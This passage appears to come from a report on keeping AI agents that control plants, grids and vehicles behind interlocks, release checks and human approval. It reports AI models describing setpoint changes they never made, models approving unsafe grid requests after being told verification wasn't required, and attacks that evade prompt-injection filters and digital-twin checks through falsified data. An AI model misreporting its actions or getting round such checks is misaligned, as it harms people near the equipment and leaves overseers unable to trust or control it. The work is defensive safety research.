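The project also had two problems that its interlocks could not detect. While preparing instructions for the model, the lead author found that the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves were swapped in the machine's configuration. Recipes that followed the labels would have opened the wrong valve, and the safety software could not have detected the error. The researchers fixed the labels before the model first ran the real machine. Later, a complete recipe ran on an empty holder because the machine has no sensor to detect whether the piece of glass is in place.

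A reply of "success" from the software again meant only that it had accepted the request, not that the machine had carried it out. In one case the software accepted a wrongly formatted command and then discarded it, which left a power supply off when the sender believed it was on. Penkov and colleagues recommend reading the machine's state after every command. Even that failed in the first run on the real machine, because the readings from the power supplies were out of date and didn't show the model that the supplies were delivering no voltage.

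Nobody tried to break the protections, so the project provides no evidence of how well they would withstand an attack. The lead author owns the company that sells the control software. The paper discloses both facts and lists 16 defects, many in that company's products. It contrasts its lack of attack tests with earlier work on a trapped-ion experiment, whose developers ran 1,932 attack scripts against their safety filter and found that attackers could evade one of its stages.

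### Keeping the AI out of the safety system

An AI that can change a safety instrumented system can cause a dangerous condition and disable the protection against it. Suppose the ordinary controls let a dangerous condition develop once every 10 years, and the safety system fails to respond 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, an accident happens about once every 1,000 years.

If the AI can also write to the safety system, and in 1 out of 10 dangerous conditions the same error or intrusion has already disabled the trip, the expected number of accidents per year rises to 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.0109, or about one every 92 years. The safety equipment is as reliable as before, but about 11 times as many accidents are expected because the failures are no longer independent.

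"Write access" has to include more than the safety program, because someone who can raise a trip limit from 90% to 99%, recalibrate its sensor or switch on a bypass can defeat the protection without changing any code. An AI can safely have a copy of the readings, ideally over a link that physically carries data in only one direction. It can then warn that a safety valve is closing more slowly than last year, and a person can decide what to do.

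A password is a weak way to enforce this separation, since an AI or an intruder might obtain it. Many safety controllers have a physical key switch that must be in the programming position before anyone can load a new program. The switch protects the controller only if people turn it back afterward. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia could tamper with safety controllers because someone had left the switches in the programming position.

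### Bypasses

People sometimes have good reasons to bypass a protection. A technician testing a pressure sensor has to bypass its trip, or the test will shut down the plant. A low-flow trip has to be off for the first seconds after a pump starts. The plant therefore needs a safe way to bypass protections.

When two redundant trips protect a vessel, the system should automatically reject a request to bypass one while the other is bypassed. Suppose each trip fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. Bypassing one trip raises the chance of having no automatic protection to 1 in 100, which may be acceptable for an hour with an operator watching the gauge. Bypassing the second removes the automatic protection entirely. Two people could approve these bypasses separately, and each request would look reasonable by itself.

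Three Mile Island had two backup lines for feeding water to its steam generators, and closed valves had cut off both when the accident began, according to the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979). Running the plant in that state violated its license, according to an article published by the American Institute of Physics. Evidently, no interlock enforced this rule. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the backup pumps were running but missed two lights showing that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valves and open them.

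A bypass needs a named approver, a written reason, a substitute precaution and an expiry time. It should stay visible on the operator's screen, where no tag can cover it. An AI can help by keeping the list of active bypasses and reminding people to end them. It shouldn't be able to start or extend a bypass, or remove one from the list, because a blocked AI could otherwise use a bypass to reach its goal.

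### No list is complete

A fair criticism of this approach is that nobody can list every dangerous configuration, because there are too many combinations to review one by one. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) gives the example of ten machines with five states each, which have 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, combinations.

The traffic signal's card avoids the problem by listing the pairs of signals that are allowed. Eight signals form only 28 pairs, so an engineer can consider each one, and any pair not listed is forbidden. In a larger plant, designers can write rules that each involve only a few devices, like the one for V-201 and V-202. But Wonham and colleagues warn that rules that are each sensible can together bring a plant to a standstill. One rule might forbid stopping a pump until its outlet valve is closed, while another forbids closing the valve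 until the pump has stopped. Someone therefore has to check the rules together, which brings back the problem of size.

Limits on measured quantities cover some cases that nobody thought of. A high-pressure trip responds to a wrong chemical, a blocked vent or a failed cooler even if nobody listed those causes. Such limits don't help if every reading stays normal, as when the sputtering system coated an empty holder. To catch more unforeseen cases, a check can compute the likely result of a command before releasing it, and limits on setpoint changes can keep the plant near conditions that people already understand. The list of blocked configurations will still have gaps, so engineers have to add to it after every near miss.

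### When people learn to bypass

Blocks that are too strict are also dangerous, because they give operators reason to ignore refusals. Suppose 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, and an interlock stops it but also refuses 2% of the harmless ones. It refuses about 21 of every 1,000 commands, and about 20 of those refusals are wrong, so an operator who overrides every refusal will be right about 95% of the time. If the interlock refuses only 0.1% of harmless commands, about half of its refusals are right, and operators have much more reason to take them seriously.

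People also bypass a rule when it conflicts with another safety concern. At Atchison, the written procedure required the plant's operator to check the hose and open the fill valve. In practice, the operators let drivers open it because the drivers were already wearing protective clothing in case of a leak. The concern about leaks was sensible, but letting drivers open the valve removed the step at which someone who knew the pipes would probably have noticed the mistake. The CSB found no record that anyone had reported the change. If someone had, the company could have given its operators the clothing and kept the check.

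Ramadge and Wonham's goal of forbidding as little as possible is therefore also good safety practice. It also helps if a refusal names the missing condition, such as "V-201 is not proved closed," so the operator can fix it. If operators bypass the same interlock every week, plant staff should first suspect the interlock or its sensor.

Blocks work best when they give people no reason to bypass them. After the accident, the Atchison plant and its supplier chose a uniquely shaped fitting for the sulfuric acid line so no other delivery hose can connect to it. It never delays a correct delivery, and it prevents a wrong connection even if everyone involved has misread the label.

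## Predicting the physical result before releasing a command

The fitting on the Atchison acid line works because acid must never enter the bleach tank. But the safety of many commands depends on conditions at the time. Suppose two identical power lines run to a town, and each can carry 100 megawatts (MW). In the morning, the town uses 80 MW, so opening the breaker on one line is safe because the other can carry the full load. At noon, the town uses 150 MW, and the same command would overload the remaining line by 50 MW.

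An engineer could write an interlock for these two lines that keeps both breakers closed while the town uses more than 100 MW. But in a grid with hundreds of lines, opening one line shifts its power onto many others, in proportions that depend on which power plants are running and which lines are already out. A release check therefore has to calculate what the command would do in the grid's current state.

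On November 4, 2006, the German grid operator E.ON Netz switched off a double line without first calculating whether the grid could then survive the loss of any one line. It had agreed to the shutdown so that a shipyard could move a cruise ship down the river Ems. According to the *Final Report* by UCTE, the association of continental Europe's grid operators, E.ON Netz and its neighbors had studied the plan for 1 a.m. on November 5 and reduced cross-border trading for those hours. The shipyard then asked for a time three hours earlier, and the neighbors heard about the change only that evening, too late to reduce trading. Just before the switching, E.ON Netz's staff wrongly judged from experience that the grid would still be secure.

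Half an hour later, another line was close to its limit. The staff connected two parts of a substation, expecting this to lower the line's current by about 80 amperes. Simulations after the event showed that the connection raised it by 67 amperes. The line shut down, then others did, and more than 15 million households lost power.

### Trying the command on a copy of the grid

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, describes a release check that makes this kind of calculation for every command an AI agent proposes. It relies on a digital twin, a computer model that represents the equipment in its current state. The check has four steps:

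1. The agent's command must take one of four forms: change a generator's output, open a line, cut part of the demand at one point, or do nothing. The check verifies that the named equipment exists and that the numbers are in range.
2. Software applies the command to a read-only copy of the grid's current state.
3. It calculates the new power flows with a standard simplification called DC power flow. The flow on each line is b(θ₁ − θ₂), where b depends on the line and θ₁ and θ₂ describe the timing of the alternating voltage at its two ends.
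4. The check compares the predicted state with a safe set. In that set the grid stays in one piece, every line and generator is within its limits, and any cut in demand stays within a total budget and a stricter one for critical users.

The release rule is:

G(x, a) = 1[a has a valid form] × 1[f̂(x, a) ∈ S]

Here x is the current state, a is the command, f̂(x, a) is the predicted state and S is the safe set. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. The check releases the command only if G is 1. For the breaker at noon, the calculation would predict 150 MW on a line rated for 100 MW, so G would be 0.

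When the check refuses a command, nothing on the grid changes. The check lists the limits the command would have broken and passes the decision to a human operator or a separately certified controller. *GridAnchor* (2026), a similar verifier for a group of AI agents, can repair commands as well as refuse them. This may keep more equipment running, but the repaired command differs from the one that was approved, so it would need its own approval under the narrow permissions described earlier.

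Rafy proves that no released command leads out of the safe set if three assumptions hold: every request passes through the check, the equipment carries out only released commands, and the twin predicts exactly every quantity that the safe set uses. An engineer can confirm the first two by inspecting the wiring and access rights, but the third is never quite true of a real grid.

### What happens when the model is wrong

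Rafy tested the check on a small standard grid with 14 connection points and 20 lines. In 500 trials that represented attacks, the proposals included 421 unsafe commands. A random source generated the proposals, and Rafy had set it to pick an unsafe command 84% of the time, so the trials don't measure how often an attacker could fool a language model.

A check that looked only at format released all 421 unsafe commands. A text filter that looked for four phrases typical of prompt injection released 210, because it missed disguised instructions and those planted in retrieved documents. The physical check released none and blocked no safe command. It typically took 0.18 milliseconds, though it would take longer on a larger grid.

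Rafy points out that the zero was nearly guaranteed because the same model decided which commands were unsafe and which to release. The result confirms that the software follows its own rules. To test the check further, Rafy introduced differences between its model and the simulated grid. The table shows the share of truly unsafe commands that the check released.

| Size of the error | True demand above or below the measurements, by up to this much | True line ratings below the modeled ones, by this much |
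|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Errors in demand partly cancel out, since some points use more than the check assumes and others less. The rating errors don't cancel out, because each one makes a line look stronger than it is. A plant's engineers should therefore look hardest for errors that all go in the same direction, such as ratings that nobody has reduced as the equipment aged.

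A limit can plausibly be off by 20%. The line that failed first in 2006 had protection at both ends, set to shut it down at 3,000 amperes on E.ON Netz's side but at 2,100 on its neighbor's. E.ON Netz told the investigators that its dispatchers hadn't known the lower figure, although the neighbor said it had supplied that figure years earlier. A release check using 3,000 amperes would have been as wrong as the dispatchers were.

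### Slowing down near a limit

A rule like TwinGridShield's treats a command that ends barely inside a limit the same as one that ends far from it. For a quantity that changes step by step, such as a tank's level, the check can instead allow smaller and smaller changes as the limit gets closer. A control barrier function does this with a number h that measures the remaining room and must never fall below zero. The condition for each step is:

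h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now)

Suppose a tank's limit is 10 meters, its level is 9 meters and γ is 0.1. The remaining room is h = 1 meter, and at least 0.9 meters must remain after the next step, so the level may rise by at most 0.1 meters. An AI that requested a rise of 0.3 meters would get 0.1. If the level rises by 0.1 meters, at least 0.81 meters must remain after the following step, which allows a further rise of up to 0.09 meters.

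After n steps, at least 0.9ⁿ meters remain, which is about 0.35 meters after ten steps and never reaches zero. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) proves the general case the same way, by multiplying by the factor at each step. With γ at 0.5, the level could rise by half a meter in the first step, so a larger γ lets the tank fill faster but leaves less room for error.

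The guarantee holds only if every safe state has an available command that satisfies the inequality, as the definition in *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) requires. Suppose the tank has a floor area of 10 square meters and fills through V-101 as before, at 2 cubic meters a minute, with up to 3 cubic meters more while the valve closes. The level rises by 0.2 meters a minute, and by up to another 0.3 meters after the close command. At 9.8 meters with the valve fully open, the inequality allows a rise of only 0.02 meters, and no command can keep it that small. The tank may overflow even though h was positive at the last check.

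Subtracting the unavoidable rise from h fixes this. With the valve fully open, h becomes 10 − 0.3 − the level, so it reaches zero at 9.7 meters, when closing the valve can still prevent an overflow.

### Keeping a way back

Finding a suitable h can be very difficult for equipment more complicated than a tank. A predictive safety filter avoids this problem by planning a path to safety at every step. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) proposed such a filter for software that learns by trial and error. The filter lets a command through only if it can find a path from the resulting state to a region where a known controller can keep the equipment safe.

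In the same tank example, an AI sends a request every minute to leave the valve fully open for another minute. The recovery action is to close the valve.

| Level now | Level after another minute | Highest level if the valve then closes | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 m | 9.4 m | 9.7 m | Release |
| 9.4 m | 9.6 m | 9.9 m | Release |
| 9.6 m | 9.8 m | 10.1 m | Refuse |

At 9.6 meters, the filter first searches for the smallest change to the AI's command that would make it safe, perhaps partly closing the valve. If it finds none, it can still use the plan it computed a minute earlier, which was to close the valve at 9.6 meters and let the level peak at 9.9. As long as the model is right, each released command leaves a plan that still works if the next request fails.

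The model is never exactly right. If a valve lets in 4 cubic meters instead of 3 while closing, the peak would rise to the 10-meter limit. Wabersich and Zeilinger's *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) warns that even minor deviations can make such a filter fail, and adds a recovery method that steers the system back toward states where a plan exists.

These filters can also reject safe commands. Suppose a driverless truck approaches a railroad crossing with no train in sight, and its fallback is to brake to a stop. Driving straight across would be safe, but a filter that checks only whether the truck could drive on for a tenth of a second and then brake safely will stop it before the tracks, because braking a moment later would leave it standing on them.

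In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) trace this excessive caution to judging safety by the backup maneuver rather than by what the machine was about to do. Gatekeeper, one of the three methods they compare, also tries switching to the backup at later moments. It would find that the truck can cross first and brake on the far side, so it would let the truck continue. They proved that gatekeeper accepts every command that the one-step version accepts, and can accept more.

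### Filters on a fighter jet and a walking robot

Much of the work on safety filters has stayed in simulation, but one filter has flown on a modified F-16 fighter jet. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report five flights in September 2024 during which a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The filter kept calculating whether the aircraft could still make a level 180-degree turn without breaking a limit. As the room for that turn shrank, it mixed the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

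command = (1 − λ) · pilot + λ · turn

λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from a limit and the pilot is flying normally, and it reaches 1 at the limit, where the turn completely replaces the pilot's control. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then to dive below 18,700 feet.

The filter passed all 14 tests, though in the g-force test the aircraft went slightly past the limits. The filter enforced those limits by keeping the command between 0.2 and 4 g, because in its simplified model the aircraft would then stay in the same range. The real aircraft responded with a delay and overshot by fractions of a g. An engineer can allow for this by keeping the command slightly inside the true limits, but must measure the overshoot first.

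Having a person try to break the limits is a more relevant test of a release check than ordinary flying, though an AI pilot might find combinations of commands that a human wouldn't try.

How far ahead a filter looks also depends on how long the machine can wait for a calculation. *Shield-Loco* (2026) tested a filter on a four-legged robot walking among obstacles. With a longer look-ahead, the filter interfered less because it found gentler corrections, but each calculation took about 400 milliseconds instead of 200. The robot stayed upright because a separate controller adjusted its legs 50 times a second in the meantime. The same delay would hardly matter for a tank that fills over several minutes.

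Process plants may not even have a suitable model to run. The dissertation *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that many industrial sites lack the detailed digital descriptions its approach needs.

### Effects that nobody put in the model

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, shows how a sensible action can cause harm by changing a quantity that nobody was checking. About half an hour before the blackout, power in the grid began to swing back and forth. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains that Spain's grid operator responded with established measures, including reconnecting ten lines and reducing exports to France. These calmed the swings but also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines push voltage up. Power plants began to disconnect to protect themselves, which raised the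 voltage further.

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* summarizes the official investigation, which found many interacting causes, including gaps in voltage control. The operator's measures were therefore only part of the cause.

A check like TwinGridShield's would probably have approved reconnecting the lines, since each extra line takes some of the load off the others. DC power flow doesn't calculate voltage, a gap Rafy acknowledges. A fuller calculation does, but someone still has to decide which voltages and chain reactions to test. According to Bialek, researchers had mostly studied voltages that were too low, and this blackout was the first major one caused by voltages that were too high.

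Harm can also occur after the period that the prediction covers. Suppose an AI reduces the cooling of a chemical reactor. The temperature may rise by only 2°C in ten minutes, well within the limit, while the reaction builds toward a runaway an hour later. A filter that predicts only ten minutes ahead would approve the command, and might not predict the runaway until it was too late to stop. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in physical systems, recommends matching the length of the prediction to the physical process rather than to the next control step.

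Wear is harder to catch this way because it builds up over many commands. Starting a large motor once is harmless, but starting it 40 times in a day may burn out its windings. Each start would pass if checked separately, so the check also needs to count recent starts.

A physics check also can't show whether anyone wanted the action, as the excavator tests showed. TwinGridShield would release a command to cut power to part of a town as long as the cut fit the budget, even if no operator had asked for it.

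### When the AI and the check share false data

The AI and the check that predicts a command's physical result often use the same measurements, so false data can lead the AI to propose a bad command and the check to approve it.

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested this on a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations. The operator was holding back some of their output, and each request was to release it. Releasing too much would push the voltage past the limit of 5% above normal. When the data had not been falsified, a check based on a digital twin approved 3% of the unsafe requests, none of which would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%, and refused 3% of the safe ones.

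Xia then simulated an attacker who falsified the reports from the solar installations. The check approved 95% of the unsafe requests, although it included standard tests for inconsistent data. Local grids have few sensors, so the check had few other measurements to compare with the false reports. Asking the installations for new readings barely helped, because the attacker falsified those too.

Reading four electricity meters that report through a separate channel did help. Xia's check adds the predicted rise to each meter's reading and compares the sum with the limit. Suppose the false data put the voltage at 3% above normal and the request would add 1.5 percentage points. The total of 4.5% looks safe, but if a meter shows 4%, the total is 5.5% and the check rejects the request. The check can also carry out a quarter or half of the request first and compare the actual rise with the predicted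 one. Together, these steps cut approvals of unsafe requests to 3.1%.

The four readings were much less useful when Xia fed them into the general estimate of the grid's state, which the false reports also affected. When both methods were set to refuse safe requests about equally often, the general estimate approved 32% of the unsafe requests and the direct comparison approved 8%. A plant that installs an independent level gauge should likewise compare its reading directly with the limit instead of averaging it with the suspect gauge's reading.

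An attacker could get past the improved check by reporting that the solar installations were already near full output. The model then predicted almost no further rise, and the check allowed 87% of the unsafe requests. Xia fixed this by starting the calculation from the output the operator had commanded rather than the output the installations reported. Attacks designed against the corrected check still succeeded 20% of the time.

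Accidental errors in the records also led to unsafe approvals. When the records listed an installation on the wrong phase of the three-phase grid, the original check approved 42% of the unsafe requests and the improved check approved 12%.

Xia also had three Claude models from November 2026 make the requests. They did better than the original check because they usually read the independent meters without being told to. Under attack, none approved an unsafe request in full until Xia added a note that verification wasn't required. Haiku 5.5 then approved two of 29, Sonnet 5.5 approved one, and Opus 5.5 approved none. Because the models were cautious, they released only 68% to 76% of the solar power that was safe to release, compared with 96% for a simple script behind the improved check.

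In a further test, Haiku and Sonnet could call the improved check themselves, and did so in at least 93% of runs. Making the check compulsory didn't reduce the number of violations, nearly all of which came from requests it had wrongly approved. For a script that never called the check, the compulsory version blocked all 52 unsafe requests made under attack. Requiring a check protects against an AI that skips it, but correcting the check's own errors requires better evidence.

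### Margins and lost output

The obvious way to handle an uncertain prediction is to add a safety margin and refuse commands that come close to the limit as well as those that cross it. Xia's results show that this can have serious drawbacks.

| Check | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests refused without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Digital twin with data tests | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a 0.5% margin | 71% | 51% |
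| The same, with a 1% margin | 22% | 100% |
| Digital twin with independent meters and a trial step | 3% | 22% |

Every safe request in this test was deliberately set within 1% of the limit, so a margin would reject a much smaller share of safe requests on an ordinary day. The comparison still favors the meters, because an attacker who knows the margin can falsify the data a little more. Margins work better against unintentional errors. Without an attack, the 0.5% margin cut approvals for installations on the wrong phase from 42% to 13%, about as much as the meters and trial step did.

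A safety margin can also help even when it is smaller than the error in the distance information. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026), a simulated robot carried objects near battery terminals. The safety filter kept a 10-millimeter margin, but its distance information was off by 20 millimeters. The filter still reduced hazardous runs from 27% to 9%, though the robot completed its task in only 38% of runs, compared with 44% when the information was accurate.

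The cost of a margin is easiest to judge in money. Suppose a power line has a nominal rating of 100 MW, but the true figure could be 20% lower. A check that treats the rating as 80 MW gives up 20 MW whenever the line is busy. If replacing that power costs an extra $50 per megawatt-hour and the line is busy for 500 hours a year, the margin costs $500,000 a year. Measurements that narrow the uncertainty to 5% would reduce this to $125,000, so they would recover their cost in the first year if they cost no more than $375,000.

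## What human approval catches and misses

When a release check blocks a command, it often passes the decision to a person, as TwinGridShield does. Many driverless cars also send a person a request for help when their software has low confidence. People can notice things that no sensor measures, but their approval adds safety only if they can tell a good command from a bad one.

### What an approver needs

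Suppose an AI asks a supervisor to approve opening valve V-101 to 40%. If the tank's gauge reads too low, the supervisor's screen shows the same false level that misled the AI. To catch the error, she needs independent evidence, such as a second gauge or a call to someone standing at the tank. The AI's own summary is a poor substitute, since the models in the Korean air-handling runs reported setpoint changes they had never made.

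She also has to know the plant well enough to realize, for example, that a pump is out for repair and the tank won't drain. She needs time to check while the command is still useful, and the power to refuse it. If her manager questions every refusal but never an approval, she will soon learn to approve.

In the earlier example, 12 of every 1,000 proposals were wrong, 10 because of poor reasoning and 2 because of false information. An approver who looks only at the AI's screen might catch 8 of the 10 and neither of the 2, so 4 wrong commands would get through. If a better model makes only 1 reasoning error per 1,000 proposals, she can catch at most that one, and the 2 errors caused by false information still get through. At that point, a second gauge would help more than reading the proposals more carefully.

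A person can be involved in three main ways.

| Form of approval | What the supervisor does about V-101 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | Accepts or refuses "40% open" before release | Many requests turn approval into a habit |
| Limits in advance | Allows 20% to 45% until noon, while the level is below 60% | Nobody looks again if something changes that the limits don't mention |
| Watching with a stop button | Lets the AI act and stops it if something looks wrong | The stop comes after the movement has started |

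A person watching the machine can prevent harm only if she can react before it happens, and around moving machinery she often can't. Approving limits in advance lets her decide without time pressure, but software then has to enforce those limits.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. It flashed its red lights and extended two stop arms, which under Texas law means other drivers must stop. An empty Waymo driverless car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Three other vehicles then drove past the bus in the lane next to it.

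The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. There was no crash.

The NTSB warns that these findings may change. It has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the agent answered "No" in daylight on a clear morning. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on how driverless car companies use remote staff, raises the possibility that a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. An ordinary delay is an unlikely explanation, because Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay of about 0.15 seconds for its US centers, and the stop arms were still out when the car moved off. A frozen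 image could have misled the agent, or the agent could have misread a current image by looking too quickly.

Waymo's main protection against bad advice is that the car can reject it. This works well when an agent suggests a path and the car's sensors detect a cyclist in it, but less well when the agent answers a question of fact, because the car may have no better information to check the answer against.

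In Austin, a wrong "Yes" would only have kept the car waiting a little longer, while a wrong "No" sent it past children boarding a bus. The system could therefore accept a "Yes" from one agent but require two for a "No". The second agent would add little, however, if both looked at the same unclear picture.

An interlock could instead hold the car in place whenever its cameras detect an extended stop arm, regardless of what an agent answers. This might strand the car near a broken-down bus whose arm is stuck out, but someone would have time to call the school district.

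### Investigations of the school bus violations

Waymo had already changed its software to prevent its cars from illegally passing stopped school buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a software release that August. The software could treat a car that had correctly stopped for a bus as an obstruction and drive it on to clear the road. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by November 17 and reported a recall in December.

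The update stopped the software from treating clearing the road as more important than waiting for the bus. It couldn't prevent the same violation when a remote agent made the mistake.

By December 1, Austin's school district had counted 20 citations, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo refused. Cameras on the buses gave the district independent evidence, but it had no power to keep Waymo's cars off the roads.

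NHTSA opened a second investigation on November 6, 2026, to find out whether the fix worked. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that the investigation covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents happened after the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's response that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but part of that period was summer vacation, and a violation can lead to a citation only if someone or something records it.

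The NTSB is investigating separately. Philip Koopman, who researches driverless car safety, expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*), which would put it in 2027 or early 2028.

### When thousands of requests arrive together

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars held up traffic while they waited for a response.

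City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes (Wang, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, 2026). Dividing that count by 7,000 wouldn't give a failure rate, since some cars may have stopped several times or away from a signal. Waymo told a state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026).

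The surge also slowed Waymo's phone line for emergency crews. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and at least one crew was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure".

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That can be enough when cars run into trouble at different times, but during a blackout many of them request help at once.

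Suppose 30 agents each handle one request a minute, or 1,800 an hour in total. If 2,400 requests arrive in an hour, 600 are still waiting when it ends, and the next car to send a request will wait 20 minutes. After a second hour at that rate, 1,200 are waiting and the delay is 40 minutes. Even if arrivals then fall to 1,200 an hour, the agents need two more hours to clear the backlog.

Real queues can grow faster than this, because a stuck car may block others, which then request help too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some Waymo cars were blocking other Waymo cars, so agents might have needed to free them in a particular order. Smith also suggests that poor handling of the queue may have made delays longer than the shortage of agents alone would have.

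The agents in the example could avoid the queue by spending 45 seconds on each request instead of 60, but would have less time to look. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter dated February 17, 2026, that it measures its agents' performance by correctness and handling time. Those two goals conflict in a surge. Answering an old request is also risky because the power may have returned, or a police officer may have started directing traffic, since the car sent it. A late answer should therefore expire like any other permission.

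Many of the requests during the blackout were probably nearly identical. A supervisor could have answered them together by approving a limited rule in advance, such as "treat every dark signal in this district as a four-way stop until 10 p.m., but ask if anyone is directing traffic." Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new. After the blackout, it moved toward this approach and began giving the cars information about power outages so they could cross more decisively. The cars will need fewer answers, but agents will also have fewer chances to notice something odd at a particular crossing.

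### Remote advice and remote driving

Waymo's agents advise the car, which drives itself. Waymo wrote that it had never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, but at the time it had used the tool only in training. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that its staff also can't steer, brake or accelerate a truck.

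Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter of March 2026, an operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. In *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, Lambert (2026) counted five crashes while remote operators were in control, among the 36 robotaxi incidents Tesla had reported to NHTSA.

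| Date | Place | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A metal fence, after mounting a curb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | A hidden tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | A dumpster | 1 mph |

According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, the first two crashes happened even though a second person, a safety monitor, was behind the wheel.

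Lambert writes in Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision. Crash reports leave out the takeovers that went well, so they don't show how often takeovers end in one. Five crashes in 500 takeovers would be a rate of 1%, and five in 50,000 would be 0.01%. Lambert acknowledges that nobody can calculate the rate, because Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators intervene.

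The same gap affects remote advice. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their remote agents help, and Waymo called the figure a trade secret. The public therefore can't tell how often agents prevent accidents or give wrong answers. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent replies, which makes the agents' contribution even harder to judge.

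A high crash rate wouldn't prove that remote operators drive badly, either, because they take over when the software is stuck, often in a tight space. In the Dallas crash, the car was stopped between a concrete mixer truck and the SUV it then hit.

Remote driving is inherently difficult because the driver sees a delayed picture and the car receives each command late. Tesla hasn't published its delays. With a delay of 0.15 seconds each way, like Waymo's, a car at 10 mph travels about 1.3 meters before it can respond to what the camera showed, even if the driver reacts instantly. At the 0.4 mph of the Dallas crash, it would travel only about 5 centimeters, so a poor view of the car's corners may have mattered more than the delay.

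All five crashes happened below the 10 mph limit given in Tesla's letter. If software enforced that limit each time, it kept a human mistake from causing a much worse crash, since a car has nine times as much kinetic energy at 30 mph as at 10. But the 43 robotaxi reports that Electrek later reviewed had a median speed of 1 mph, so low-speed crashes were common in Tesla's service regardless of who was driving.

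### When approval becomes a habit

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system over other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it with students in a simulated flight (*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, 1999). Some students had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, these students missed the problem 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave wrong advice, they followed it 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

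An automated system can be especially hard to supervise when its reliability stays constant. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers monitor an automated engine system while they also did two other flying tasks. The volunteers caught 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it stayed constant. They did much better when monitoring was their only task. A plant that asks an operator to approve an AI's commands between other jobs recreates the conditions in which the volunteers did worse.

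The volunteers were in simulated cockpits, and a plant operator might do better or worse than they did. Experience alone probably won't solve the problem, because a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts are also prone to automation bias and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

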